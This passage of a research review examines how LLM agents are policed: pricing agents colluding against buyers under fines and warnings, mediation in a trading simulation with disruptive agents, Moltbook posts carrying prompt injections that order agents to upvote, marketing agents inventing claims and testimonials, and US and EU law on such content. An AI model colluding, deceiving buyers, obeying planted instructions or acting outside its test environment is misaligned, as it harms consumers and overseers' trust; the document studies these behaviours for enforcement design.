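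With enforcement, the firms' combined profit fell by $13,014 per run. If each fine had taken a full round of competitive profit, fines would account for about half of that drop. The rest could reflect lower prices, but it could also reflect firms making more of the product that costs them more to produce.

Lin and colleagues measured the effect on buyers separately in a later version of their study. In one run with GPT-4.1, the firms divided the market completely and buyers' surplus fell to 73% of the competitive level. Across six models, many divided the market, but only a few held back output at buyers' expense. Applying the same measure to the penalties would show whether they helped buyers.

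### Fines without notices

Firms under enforcement received fines and a new notice every round with their status, their rival's status and advice on how to recover. Firms under the written ban saw the same text throughout. The experiment therefore can't show whether the fines or the feedback changed the behaviour of the firms under enforcement.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested a warning and a financial penalty separately, and measured prices directly. Two firms run by DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 rounds. In one condition, their prompts warned that the market was monitored. In another, the simulation deducted a penalty from their profits without telling them why. The penalty was

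chance of detection × accumulated overcharge,

where the chance of detection rose with the market price. In a third condition, a new competitor set random prices around the old competitive level.

The collusion index in the table is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. Each condition had seven runs.

| Condition | Average price | Collusion index | Runs above the competitive price |
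|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 |
| New competitor | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 |

The hidden penalty worked even though the firms' written plans contained no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. A penalty can therefore work without being announced, at least if it is applied regularly. The simulation deducted the expected penalty every round, so the firms could see their profits shrink as their prices rose.

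The warning also seemed to help, unlike the written ban in the other experiment. The two studies used different models and measured different things, and seven runs is a small sample. Still, the result is a reason not to conclude that written rules never work.

The firms' instructions mattered more than the warning or the penalty. The results above come from firms whose owners told them to avoid anything that undermines profitability. When owners instead told them that undercutting a competitor usually sells more, the index was −0.17 without any regulation. But owners have little reason to write instructions that lower their profits.

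The best intervention may also depend on the model. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez compared logging a firm's prices, asking the firm to revise a price once, and vetoing the price. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices to the competitive level, and revision requests brought DeepSeek-Chat V3's prices below it. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above the competitive level under every intervention.

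### Tools from human cartel enforcement

Governments use more than warnings, fines and suspensions against cartels. Idowu and colleagues group human anti-cartel tools into five categories and propose a version of each for AI agents. Their work is conceptual, so most of the proposals still need testing.

| Tool | Example among people | Version for AI agents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The EU fined truck makers €2.93 billion | Lower rewards, fewer tools, exclusion | Tracing a joint outcome to one agent |
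| Leniency | One truck maker revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion | Immunity for the first agent to report | False reports |
| Monitoring | Regulators screen electricity bids for suspicious patterns | Logs of messages and actions, with random audits | Similar models may act alike without coordinating |
| Market design | Shipping companies had to stop announcing possible price rises | Delayed or combined data about rivals | Useful coordination suffers too |
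| Governance | Outside observers attend bid evaluations | Separate teams for running agents and setting detection thresholds | Too many decisions for people to review |

Leniency is the least obvious fit for software because an agent can drift into collusion without any internal record of it, and then has nothing to confess. Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee (2023) that avoids this problem by rewarding a price cut instead of a confession. The platform promises to compensate the first agent to cut its price for any revenue it loses if the others retaliate. Each agent then has a reason to cut first, and if they all cut their prices, the platform never has to pay. Agents could exploit leniency schemes in general by taking turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards.

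Garra's experiment gives some support for market design, since adding a new competitor lowered prices more than the penalty did. Idowu and colleagues describe a human parallel in France, where three mobile operators avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth entered in 2012. However, a platform can't always create a competitor, and Garra notes that prices below the competitive benchmark aren't necessarily a good target.

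These tools all require someone to distinguish harmful cooperation from the useful kind. Two firms that divide a market by product gain at buyers' expense. But a platform may want to make cooperation easier between traders who deliver what they promised, since both gain and nobody else loses.

### How a mediator prevents cheating

In their July 2026 trading study, in which paid sanctions left honest agents worse off, Ng and Shen also tested other ways to support this second kind of cooperation. Each of the 18 agents produces one of three goods and needs the other two. An agent loses 1 point of utility for each unit it makes and gains 3 for each unit it consumes of a good it needs. Each agent barters with 7 to 9 neighbours. Unused goods spoil, so the agents have to keep trading.

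In an honest one-for-one swap, each side gains 2 points. An agent that cheats keeps a unit it can't use but can offer in another trade, which saves it about 1 point. The victim loses the 3 points it expected. Cheating is therefore only slightly profitable, and losing one later swap with the same partner outweighs the gain.

Mediation can rule out cheating altogether. Ng and Shen took the idea from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which lets players hand their decision to a neutral mediator with a known plan. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects for a player that delegates alone. Delegating then never gives a player less than defecting, and it gives 2 instead of 1 when the other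 player also delegates.

In the trading simulation, the agents first propose rules for the mediator and vote on them. For each trade, they then decide whether to delegate to the mediator. If both sides delegate, the mediator applies the chosen rule, for example by exchanging the goods at the agreed terms, and neither side can cheat. If only one side delegates, a separate rule applies, such as cancelling the trade. Mediation works like the ticket gates in the railway example, except that agents choose whether to use it.

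Ng and Shen ran each of eight conditions once for 200 rounds. They added four disruptive agents after round 50, four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150, bringing the total to 16 of 34 agents. The disruptive agents were simple programs that always cheated. The table shows the average utility of an honest agent.

| Condition | What it adds | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
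| Mediation | A neutral party carries out trades | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | Agents can change trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Governance ladder | Automatic warnings, fines and suspensions | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | Nothing | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Signed terms with a penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation | A visible score for each agent | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
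| Complaints | Paid complaints that an adjudicator checks | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Paid sanctions | Agents pay to reduce another's utility | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Four of the seven mechanisms did worse than communication alone. One reason may be that cheating was already unattractive, because the agents remembered how each partner had behaved and met the same neighbours repeatedly. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models always defected in one-off games, where such memories are useless.

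The governance ladder, which Ng and Shen adapted from Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, came third and had the most equal results. Its main test was lenient, since an agent could cheat in two of every five trades without triggering it. The complaints system charged 1 point to file, paid 3 to a successful victim and fined an unsuccessful one 2. If the fee isn't refundable, a victim should complain only when it is more than 60% sure of winning. The fine for a false complaint was flat, unlike the escalating penalty in Ye and Steinhardt's study.

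Contracts did surprisingly badly in the trading simulation, given that contracts and mediation were the two most effective mechanisms in Tewolde and colleagues' games. Agents had to propose, review and sign a contract before each protected exchange. They rejected or ignored about 1,450 of 4,817 contracts and broke 21% of those that came due. Only 2,717 trades took place, compared with 12,563 with communication alone.

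Mediation was free and took a single action, and agents used it for 57.8% of trades. No agent cheated in the remaining trades, which were direct. Ng and Shen think the option of mediation discouraged cheating, but agents may also have traded directly only with partners they trusted. The prompt encouraged mediation by describing delegation as an agent's strongest tool against defection.

Honest agents' utility under mediation rose from 359 to 407 as disruptive agents joined, which Ng and Shen interpret as active recovery. The agents may instead have become better at trading over time. A run with mediation and no disruptive agents would help separate the two explanations.

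### What the 13.3% loss means

Ng and Shen then replaced the simple disruptive agents with ones run by DeepSeek-V3, the same model as the honest agents, and tried six sets of instructions for them. The most damaging set told them to send messages that undermined trust between honest traders and to make offers that wasted those traders' time and goods. Honest agents' total utility fell from 1,556 to 1,350, which Ng and Shen report as a loss of 13.3%. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest agents fell by 28.5%.

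The 13.3% loss is measured against the run with simple disruptive agents, so it is the extra damage from a cleverer attack. The total damage compared with an undisturbed market is unknown. Each set of instructions was run only once, so it is also unclear how much of the loss is due to chance. The first and crudest set raised honest agents' utility by 14.0%. Ng and Shen suggest that those attackers accidentally helped by providing more goods to trade, but if that gain was random, the loss could be too.

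Ng and Shen conclude that mediation can be "bent but not broken", because honest agents still gained from trading in every round. That result is fairly easy to achieve when any two honest agents can complete a safe trade through the mediator. Their definition of robustness also requires comparing mediation with an unprotected market under the same attack, but they tested the six sets of instructions only with mediation. Losses under the other mechanisms might have been larger or smaller.

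Timing may have protected the mediator's rules, because the agents chose them at the start, before any disruptive agents had joined. A platform that allowed later votes would have to stop newcomers from weakening the rules, which could be difficult when newcomers make up nearly half the population.

Mediation also protects only the agents that take part in a trade. The two firms in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market could use a mediator to guarantee that neither entered the other's market, which would leave buyers worse off. A mediator that checks delivery also can't verify whether an advertisement is true. A marketplace could hold a buyer's payment until the buyer confirms that the product matches its description, but this would help only with claims the buyer can check.

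## How agents on Moltbook respond to harmful posts

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026 and works much like Reddit. Unlike the simulated markets above, it has agents with real owners and penalties that no researcher designed. Agents there sometimes warn each other about harmful posts, so researchers can look for informal enforcement outside the laboratory.

### How agents join, post and vote

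Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the owner connects the agent to the site by installing a Moltbook add-on and confirming the account by email and with a post on X. The agent then regularly downloads a checklist from Moltbook and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. Owners can add their own instructions. One set used in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) told agents to act on their own judgment and not wait for human input.

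Agents post in topic communities called submolts, comment on posts, and vote them up or down. Each agent has a public score called karma. Downvotes are very rare. Over 40 days, Zerhoudi and colleagues counted about 3.16 million upvotes and 19,340 downvotes on posts, and 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments. The checklist had no voting step until about 1 March, which may partly explain why downvotes were so rare.

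Moltbook's operators write the rules, limit how much new agents can post, and label some posts as spam. Even so, 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes such environments as lightly moderated.

On 10 March, Meta said it had agreed to buy Moltbook and that the team would join its Superintelligence Labs (Bloomberg, *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents*, 2026). The homepage has shown more than 2.8 million agents, but *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found only about 185,000 active ones. The studies of warnings and complaints below use data from before the sale, so the site may work differently now.

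### Warnings under posts that give instructions

Bad advice can do more damage on Moltbook than on most forums, because a reader may be an agent that can run commands on its owner's computer. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) studied how agents respond to posts that urge others to act. Their sample contains 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents, taken from a public archive run by Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory.

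Each post's score was the share of its words that appeared on a list of instruction words, which includes "do", "use", "run", "should", "must" and "how to". A post with at least one term from the list counted as action-inducing, and 7,173 posts (18.4% of the total) met this criterion.

Manik and Wang also used keywords to sort the comments into endorsement, norm enforcement, toxicity and other. Words such as "unsafe", "risky" or "don't do this" marked a comment as norm enforcement. Most comments fell into the "other" group, endorsement was more common than norm enforcement, and toxicity was rare. Norm enforcement made up a larger share of the comments on action-inducing posts than on other posts, while endorsement made up a slightly smaller share. Manik and Wang call the difference significant, but the text of their paper gives neither the percentages nor a statistical test, so it is hard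 to judge the difference's size or reliability.

Keyword matching can also misclassify agreement as enforcement. If a post advises agents never to run unknown code, it counts as action-inducing because it contains "run", and a comment agreeing that unknown code is unsafe counts as a warning against the post. Manik and Wang had no check on whether a post deserved its warning, whereas Ye and Steinhardt could compare accusations with a reference verifier's judgement.

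The archive also contains few of Moltbook's comments. On 31 January it held 2,812, while Moltbook reported 232,813. At least 85% of the posts in the sample have no archived comments, although many of them probably had comments on the site. The sample therefore can't show how often risky posts received no criticism.

Manik and Wang didn't measure whether readers followed the instructions or whether the poster behaved differently afterwards. Risky posts could draw more warnings even if the warnings deterred nobody. A critical comment doesn't automatically take votes or access away from the poster, whereas a report in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations can get an agent banned. If it takes away neither, the penalty in Becker's deterrence condition is zero, and even certain criticism wouldn't deter an agent that cares only about its score.

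A warning could still penalise the poster if readers withheld upvotes because of it. It could also protect readers without changing the poster's behaviour. But comments might help a harmful post. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that posts with more comments tended to have more upvotes (a correlation of 0.317), perhaps because comments and upvotes each make a post more visible.

### Complaints about a flood of token posts

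In February, agents spammed the site with huge numbers of posts to create, or "mint", tokens under a scheme called mbc-20. This gave researchers a clearer violation to study, because the posts have a fixed format that a program can identify without guessing from keywords. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,335 agents over the site's first month and found that token posts made up 57.2% of all posts, and 96.0% of those on 9 February.

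Feng and colleagues looked for reactions in 160 communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, 47 of which had received token posts. They found 886 posts discussing the scheme, of which 305 were complaints. One agent wrote that "my feed is 90% JSON blobs", referring to the format of the token posts. Some complaints came from communities that the spam hadn't reached.

Feng and colleagues describe the complaints as active norm enforcement, but they appeared in only 21 of the 47 affected communities. Across the site, there were nearly 2,000 token posts for each of the 305 complaints, not counting complaints made in comments. The study also doesn't test whether the complaints reduced the spam, and an agent that only runs a minting script may never read them.

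On 14 February, Moltbook's operators banned cryptocurrency promotion in m/general, the largest community, by adding a rule to the instructions that agents download. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that daily cryptocurrency posts there then fell by 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167. But their share of the community's posts only fell from 40.5% to 35.7%, so total posting must have dropped by about 80%. Most of the decline in cryptocurrency posts would therefore have happened even if their share had stayed the same. The share later fell to 15.1%, then rose to 53.1% after the operators loosened the advice on following other agents and introduced a puzzle to verify new posts.

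Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits change behaviour but soft guidance doesn't. Their most striking example is a limit of three posts and 20 comments in an agent's first 24 hours, after which average first-day activity fell from 32.9 actions to 4.0. But the limit alone can't explain why new agents still averaged 3.6 posts, more than it allowed, and only about 0.4 other actions, far fewer than it allowed. Many of the new agents may have been accounts created just to mint tokens, which would have had little reason to comment.

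### Whether criticised agents reply

Criticism can only change an agent's behaviour if the agent notices it. In *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared five Moltbook communities with similar ones on Reddit. They searched for comments that challenged an earlier comment, for example by asking for a source, and checked whether the challenged author came back.

| After a challenge | Reddit | Moltbook |
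|---|---|---|
| Anyone replies | 58.8% | 1.8% |
| The challenged author returns | 40.9% | 1.2% |
| The author returns and properly addresses the challenge in a longer exchange | 34.4% | 0.4% |

The last figure for Moltbook represents four of 1,005 challenges. The challenges were also identified by keyword, and a language model classified only 22% of the apparent challenges on Moltbook as real, compared with 66% on Reddit. Correcting for this reduces the gap in replies from about 33-fold to 11-fold.

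The models can respond to criticism. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave models the same challenges but varied whether they could see the text of the challenge, received a notification or had more than one turn. GPT-5.4 showed signs of correcting or clarifying its statement 40.9% of the time when it could see the challenge and 7.8% when it couldn't. When the researchers replaced the challenge with an uncritical comment on the same topic, the rate was 7.3%, so the disagreement caused the increase.

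Moltbook's checklist didn't tell agents to look for replies to their posts until the redesign of about 1 March, which made this their first priority. Over the next four days, agents took part in 12.7% of the threads they had started, compared with 13.1% before. Four days may be too short to see an effect, but the result is a reason not to assume that a new instruction solves the problem. The reinforcement learners that acquired norms from public sanctions had a full record of those sanctions to train on, while many Moltbook agents apparently don't read the comments on their own posts.

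To test for deterrence, researchers could add warnings to a random half of comparable risky posts, make sure the authors see the warnings, and compare what the two groups of authors post next.

### Whether approval changes behaviour

Feng and colleagues also compared what agents wrote before and after their most popular post. Of 9,214 agents, 71.0% wrote posts less similar to their own profile afterwards. Average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256, which they attribute to the upvotes. But similarity also fell over an agent's first week, from 0.509 to 0.476, in a separate analysis of posts and comments that did not consider upvotes. The wave of token posts could also have lowered similarity. Comparing these agents with similar ones that never had a popular post would help separate these explanations.

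The most popular agents also wrote about 60% of their posts after their greatest success, compared with about 35% for agents with little karma. Upvotes may have encouraged them to post more, but agents that keep posting also have more chances to collect karma. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents' later posts didn't adapt to upvotes and comments more than chance would predict. Approval therefore hasn't been shown to steer these agents more reliably than criticism does.

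### Manipulation for votes and sales

Some agents tried to get upvotes by giving orders to their readers. In *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, Riegler and Gautam (2026) found prompt injections in 506 (2.6%) of 19,802 posts from 28 to 31 January. Prompt injections are instructions hidden in ordinary content to take control of an AI system that reads it. One account published 60 posts, nearly all duplicates, that told agents to upvote them and follow another account. Riegler and Gautam call such techniques effective, but they didn't measure how many agents obeyed.

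The researchers also found ordinary spam and promotion. One account posted the same comment 65 times, another posted 52 identical advertisements, and a bot that let agents tip each other in tokens advertised itself in 125 comments. Cryptocurrency came up in 3,830 posts (19.3%). Of these, 198 matched patterns associated with pump-and-dump schemes, in which promoters talk up an asset to sell it at a higher price.

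Posts promoting two new tokens had 87,674 and 100,397 upvotes, and another post had 315,446. Riegler and Gautam suggest that votes on some of the most popular posts may have been manipulated. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, which cover the same days, no post has more than 7,858 upvotes. The site may have removed votes later, or the two datasets may contain different posts. The number of posts is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues report about 7.9 million by 17 February, while Zerhoudi and colleagues report only 1.3 million by 9 March.

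*Agents in the Wild* (2026) found that cryptocurrency posts had an average score of 34.3, compared with 96.3 for other posts. The lower score could indicate mild disapproval, but downvotes are so rare that it mostly reflects fewer upvotes. The cryptocurrency group is also too broad because the keyword search caught posts that merely mentioned "MOLT", part of the site's name.

Zerhoudi and colleagues used a classifier to label about 2.5 million posts and comments. Ten accounts produced a fifth of all the content labelled toxic, manipulative or malicious, yet received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. That is 368 upvotes for every downvote, but the ratio for the whole site was about 196 to one. The figures show that agents don't punish harmful accounts with downvotes, but are weak evidence that agents prefer harmful content.

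The classifier also labelled 16.9% of the content as promotion. It didn't check the claims against the products, so it can't show how much of the promotion was misleading.

### The people behind the agents

Some posts on Moltbook came from people. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent 'social network'* reports that an unsecured database let people impersonate agents, and that human users staged a viral post in which an agent called for a secret language. Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook* reports that a person who joined the site posing as an agent found mostly spam and scams.

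People can also steer real agents. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler says the most prolific manipulators "were instructed to have this behaviour". Warnings could also come from instructions. An owner may have told an agent to be cautious, and Moltbook's own files recommended correcting incorrect posts. Manik and Wang describe the warnings as emergent regulation, but their data can't distinguish that from agents following instructions.

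It is also unclear how many people run the agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that nearly all of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agents had exactly one agent each, and concluded that there were no bot farms. However, 71.1% of those accounts had a default picture and no biography, so one person could have created many of them. *Agents in the Wild* found signs that a few operators were each running several agents to promote tokens and extract information. One person may therefore control several of the agents that complain about a post or upvote it.

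If an owner told an agent to spam, a critical reply goes to the agent rather than to the owner, who could change the instructions. The agent may never read the reply, and the owner may not be watching.

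## Advertising law and platform rules for content made by AI agents

Unlike critical comments on Moltbook, advertising law bypasses the agent. A court can't fine software, so regulators pursue the companies behind it.

Suppose a small company sells a case for a sports watch. It gives a marketing agent the product description and tells it to increase sales. The agent posts on a social platform that the case is soft silicone, much as one of El and Zou's trained models did, but the case is actually hard plastic. The seller, the agent's developer and the platform all had a part in this.

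### The seller's liability in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) explains that to prove deception, the FTC must show that a representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, and that it is material, meaning that it matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to show that any particular buyer was deceived.

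The silicone claim meets the first two conditions, and probably the third, since softness is a reason to buy a watch case. None of the three depends on the seller's state of mind, so it is no defense that nobody told the agent to mention silicone. The FTC also expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they publish it. A seller that lets an agent post unread text has no such basis for any claim the agent adds.

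For a first false claim, the FTC usually seeks an order to stop, and fines follow only if the company breaks that order. The expected fine for a first violation in Becker's deterrence condition is therefore close to zero. The FTC can obtain refunds for buyers in some cases, but the Supreme Court removed its quickest way to get them in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). Competitors can sue over false advertising under the Lanham Act, but they have to pay for the lawsuit, and few would do so over one watch case.

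### When the agent invents a customer

The seller faces more legal risk if the agent adds a quote from a satisfied customer who doesn't exist. The FTC's rule on reviews and testimonials, printed in the Federal Register (2024), forbids businesses to write, create or sell a review or testimonial that misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product or their experience with it. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025) template puts the maximum civil penalty at $53,088 per violation. If an invented review brings in $50, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying that maximum would outweigh the gain.

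Courts can impose these penalties only for knowing violations, so it matters what a seller knew about its agent's posts. A seller that asks for 200 five-star reviews knows they will be fake, but one that asks for "engaging posts" may not know that the agent made up a customer. In guidance on the rule, FTC staff advise businesses to look for red flags, such as many reviews within a short time or reviews of the wrong product, and not to supply the text of a testimonial without a reasonable basis for believing it. A seller with no record of any customer giving the quote would struggle to meet that standard.

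Several other parts of the rule apply to conduct that agents have shown in experiments or on Moltbook:

- Businesses can't buy fake followers, likes or views that they knew or should have known were fake, if these misrepresent their influence for a commercial purpose.
- A company can't present a review site that it controls as independent.
- Nobody may knowingly or recklessly make a false public accusation to get a consumer review removed.

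The last of these is the closest the rule comes to banning false reports, but it protects consumer reviews, not a competitor's posts. It also covers public accusations, so it probably wouldn't apply to an agent that privately reports an innocent rival to the platform.

A business that only hosts consumer reviews isn't liable for fake ones under the FTC's rule on reviews and testimonials, and FTC staff say the rule doesn't require it to investigate them. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also generally protects American platforms from liability for what others post. Advertising agencies don't have this protection, so a firm that runs marketing agents for its clients could be liable for testimonials it creates. Private individuals can't sue under the rule, so enforcement depends largely on which cases the FTC chooses to bring.

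### The Rytr case and the developer's liability

Rytr sells a writing service with more than 40 tools, one of which used to generate product reviews from a title or a few keywords. Subscribers could generate unlimited text for $29 a month. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the tool added specific details unrelated to the user's input. When it approved the settlement, the FTC said such reviews would almost certainly be false for anyone who published them. According to the FTC, some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews.

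One of the two legal theories the FTC used was "means and instrumentalities", under which a company that gives others the means to deceive the public is itself guilty of deception. Ferguson traces this doctrine to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing company that falsely labelled its products as wool. The shops that bought them knew the labels were false, but their customers didn't.

The FTC's second theory was unfairness, which requires substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. The FTC argued that Rytr was likely to "pollut[e] the marketplace with a glut of fake reviews", as quoted in the National Law Review. This is an argument about collective cost, because the harm falls on every reader of reviews and every honest business.

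The commissioners voted 3–2 to bring the case. Rytr settled, and an order of December 2024 banned it from offering any service for generating reviews. A year later, with Ferguson now chairman, the agency cancelled the order. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which a supplier can be liable for a customer's deception:

- It supplies deceptive marketing material that sellers then use.
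- Its product is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law.

The FTC found that Rytr fitted none of them. Honest customers could also use the tool to draft reviews, and the original complaint hadn't identified any generated review that was published. The unfairness theory failed for a similar reason, since the complaint hadn't shown that injury was likely. It is hard to hold one toolmaker responsible for misleading content in a marketplace if nobody has shown that its output appeared there.

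Ferguson argued in 2024 that the case against Rytr would also condemn makers of pencils, printers and billboards. That is a good objection to banning a tool just because someone could misuse it. The analogy is less convincing for Rytr, because the complaint alleged that its software, unlike a pencil, added made-up details to what the user wanted to write.

The difference matters more for agents. In the watch case example, the seller supplied a true description and the developer's software produced the false claim. This arguably belongs in the first category, deceptive material supplied to a seller. The developer would reply that it supplied a general tool and knew nothing about the watch case. The order doesn't settle the point, because the complaint against Rytr was only about providing a tool.

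It is also unclear how much a developer has to know. Experiments have shown that training models to win over an audience can increase deception, so a developer that trains its agent this way may know that some of the agent's posts will be false. But the third category concerns a customer who will use the product to deceive, and a general error rate doesn't identify such a customer. A knowledge test could also discourage developers from measuring the error rate.

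Three consumer groups wanted to go further than the original order. In the Consumer Federation of America's *Coalition Submits Comments to FTC On Generative AI Fake Review Case* (2024), they called for companies to restrict outputs when a prompt clearly shows an unlawful purpose. This would block a request for 200 fake customers but not the silicone claim, because the seller's prompt was innocent.

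The FTC's warning letter on fake reviews is dated 22 December 2025, the same day the agency released Rytr from its order. Together, the two actions show that the FTC now holds the business that publishes a false review responsible, and the maker of the tool only in limited circumstances.

### The FTC's position on agents in 2026

Ferguson applied the same reasoning to agents at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, Ferguson said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He also criticised companies for trying to avoid liability by describing agents as if they were people, and said that no new laws were needed yet.

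The remarks are clear about a seller that orders its agent to lie. The case is harder when an agent makes a deceptive claim nobody asked for, but the seller would still be liable under Section 5. The remarks are less clear about how to divide responsibility between the seller and the developer.

Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will in effect need detailed logs of who authorised a task, what the agent was allowed to do and which limits applied. This conclusion goes further than Ferguson's remark, and a speech doesn't create a legal duty. Still, in the watch case example, a log would show whether the mention of silicone came from the seller's description or from the model. That would help establish what the seller knew, which bears on any civil penalty for a fake testimonial.

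The FTC has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR, after incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments. The investigation concerns security and data handling, so it may have little relevance to advertising.

### Labelling and truthfulness in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires some AI-generated content to be identifiable, which is a separate matter from whether it is true. The transparency duties in Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, with an extension to 2 December for one of them, the marking of output by generators already on the market. Four duties could affect a marketing agent:

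- Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable way. There are exceptions, for example for standard editing.
- Companies that use AI to create deepfakes must disclose this. The definition covers realistic images, audio or video of objects and places as well as people.
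- Companies that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose this, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

The silicone post would need a machine-readable mark, which most readers would never see. It probably wouldn't need a visible label, because an ordinary product claim isn't a matter of public interest. If the agent also generated a realistic photograph of the case, the seller might have to disclose that the image was AI-generated. Violations of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

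Labelling the text would not change whether the watch case is silicone. Whether the claim is lawful depends on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which bans false or deceptive claims that are likely to make an average consumer take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, whether a person or an agent wrote them. Courts and regulators can require the trader to provide evidence for a factual claim, such as the supplier's specification for the watch case. The verifiers in Ye and Steinhardt's study had no such evidence.

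### Notices under the Digital Services Act

A platform's duties in the EU come mainly from the Digital Services Act. A platform isn't liable for hosting illegal content it doesn't know about, but it must act quickly once it finds out. The Act also rules out a general duty to monitor what users post. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on people who report illegal content, as it does on the reporting agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations.

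Under Article 16, anyone can send a notice about content they consider illegal. The sender must explain why, give the content's exact location, state a good-faith belief that the notice is accurate, and include their name and email address. The name and email address aren't required for notices about certain sexual offences against children. A notice counts as giving the platform knowledge only if a careful provider could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A rival that writes only "this case isn't silicone" may not meet that standard, but one that attaches a laboratory test might.

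The table compares this system with EscRepVote, the reputation-weighted mechanism that Ye and Steinhardt favour.

| | EscRepVote | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Any agent on the platform | Any person or organisation |
| Who decides | A small language model | The platform, which may use automated tools |
| Effect of one false report | The reporter's later reports count for less | Usually none |
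| Effect of many | Influence falls towards zero | Temporary suspension of the handling of notices |
| Warning | None | Required before a suspension |
| Old mistakes | Never expire | Count within a given period |
| Appeal | None | To the platform, then to an independent body or a court |

Article 23 requires platforms to stop handling, for a reasonable period, notices from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones. Platforms must consider the number of unfounded notices, their share of the total, the seriousness of the abuse and, where possible, the sender's intention. The same article requires them to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content.

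"Manifestly" is a high bar, since the fault has to be obvious to a layperson without any real analysis. It protects honest reporters much better than EscRepVote does. Someone who is wrong in 5% of 1,000 notices would lose most of their influence under EscRepVote, but most of those 50 errors would probably be understandable and wouldn't count under Article 23. The high bar also protects careful liars, because a platform can't easily see that a false accusation about a watch case's material is baseless, and a language model can write a different, plausible accusation for every rival. Article 23 is better suited to floods of absurd notices. Even then, a suspended sender might return with a new name and email address, just as agents can to escape a bad reputation.

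Trusted flaggers under the Act resemble reporters with a high reputation score in EscRepVote. A national regulator gives this status to organisations that have proven expertise, are independent of the platforms, and work accurately and objectively. Platforms must give their notices priority, but neither the status nor a high score decides the outcome. If a flagger sends many inaccurate notices, the platform can inform the regulator, which can suspend or withdraw the status. A newcomer can't earn the status with a few easy reports, so reputation laundering is harder than in the simulations.

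A seller whose post is removed can also appeal. The platform must give reasons for the removal and accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and it can't decide complaints by automated means alone. A rival whose notice the platform rejected can complain too. Either the seller or the rival can then go to a certified dispute body, whose decisions aren't binding. Small platforms are exempt from many of these duties, including the complaint system and Article 23.

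Platforms must publish how many notices they received, how many came from trusted flaggers, how they acted on them, and how often their automated tools made mistakes. They must also count suspensions for unfounded notices separately from suspensions for illegal content. A low number of suspensions could mean that few people abuse the system or that the platform rarely looks for abuse. A count of rejected notices by sender would distinguish the two better.

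### How sure a platform wants to be

Platforms also have their own advertising rules, such as the Meta policies that Ye and Steinhardt adapted for their marketing simulation. How strictly a platform applies them is partly a commercial decision. In November 2025, Reuters reported that Meta had internally estimated it would earn about 10% of its 2024 revenue from advertisements for scams and banned goods (*Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads, documents show*). Meta banned advertisers only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged higher prices to those below this level that still looked suspicious.

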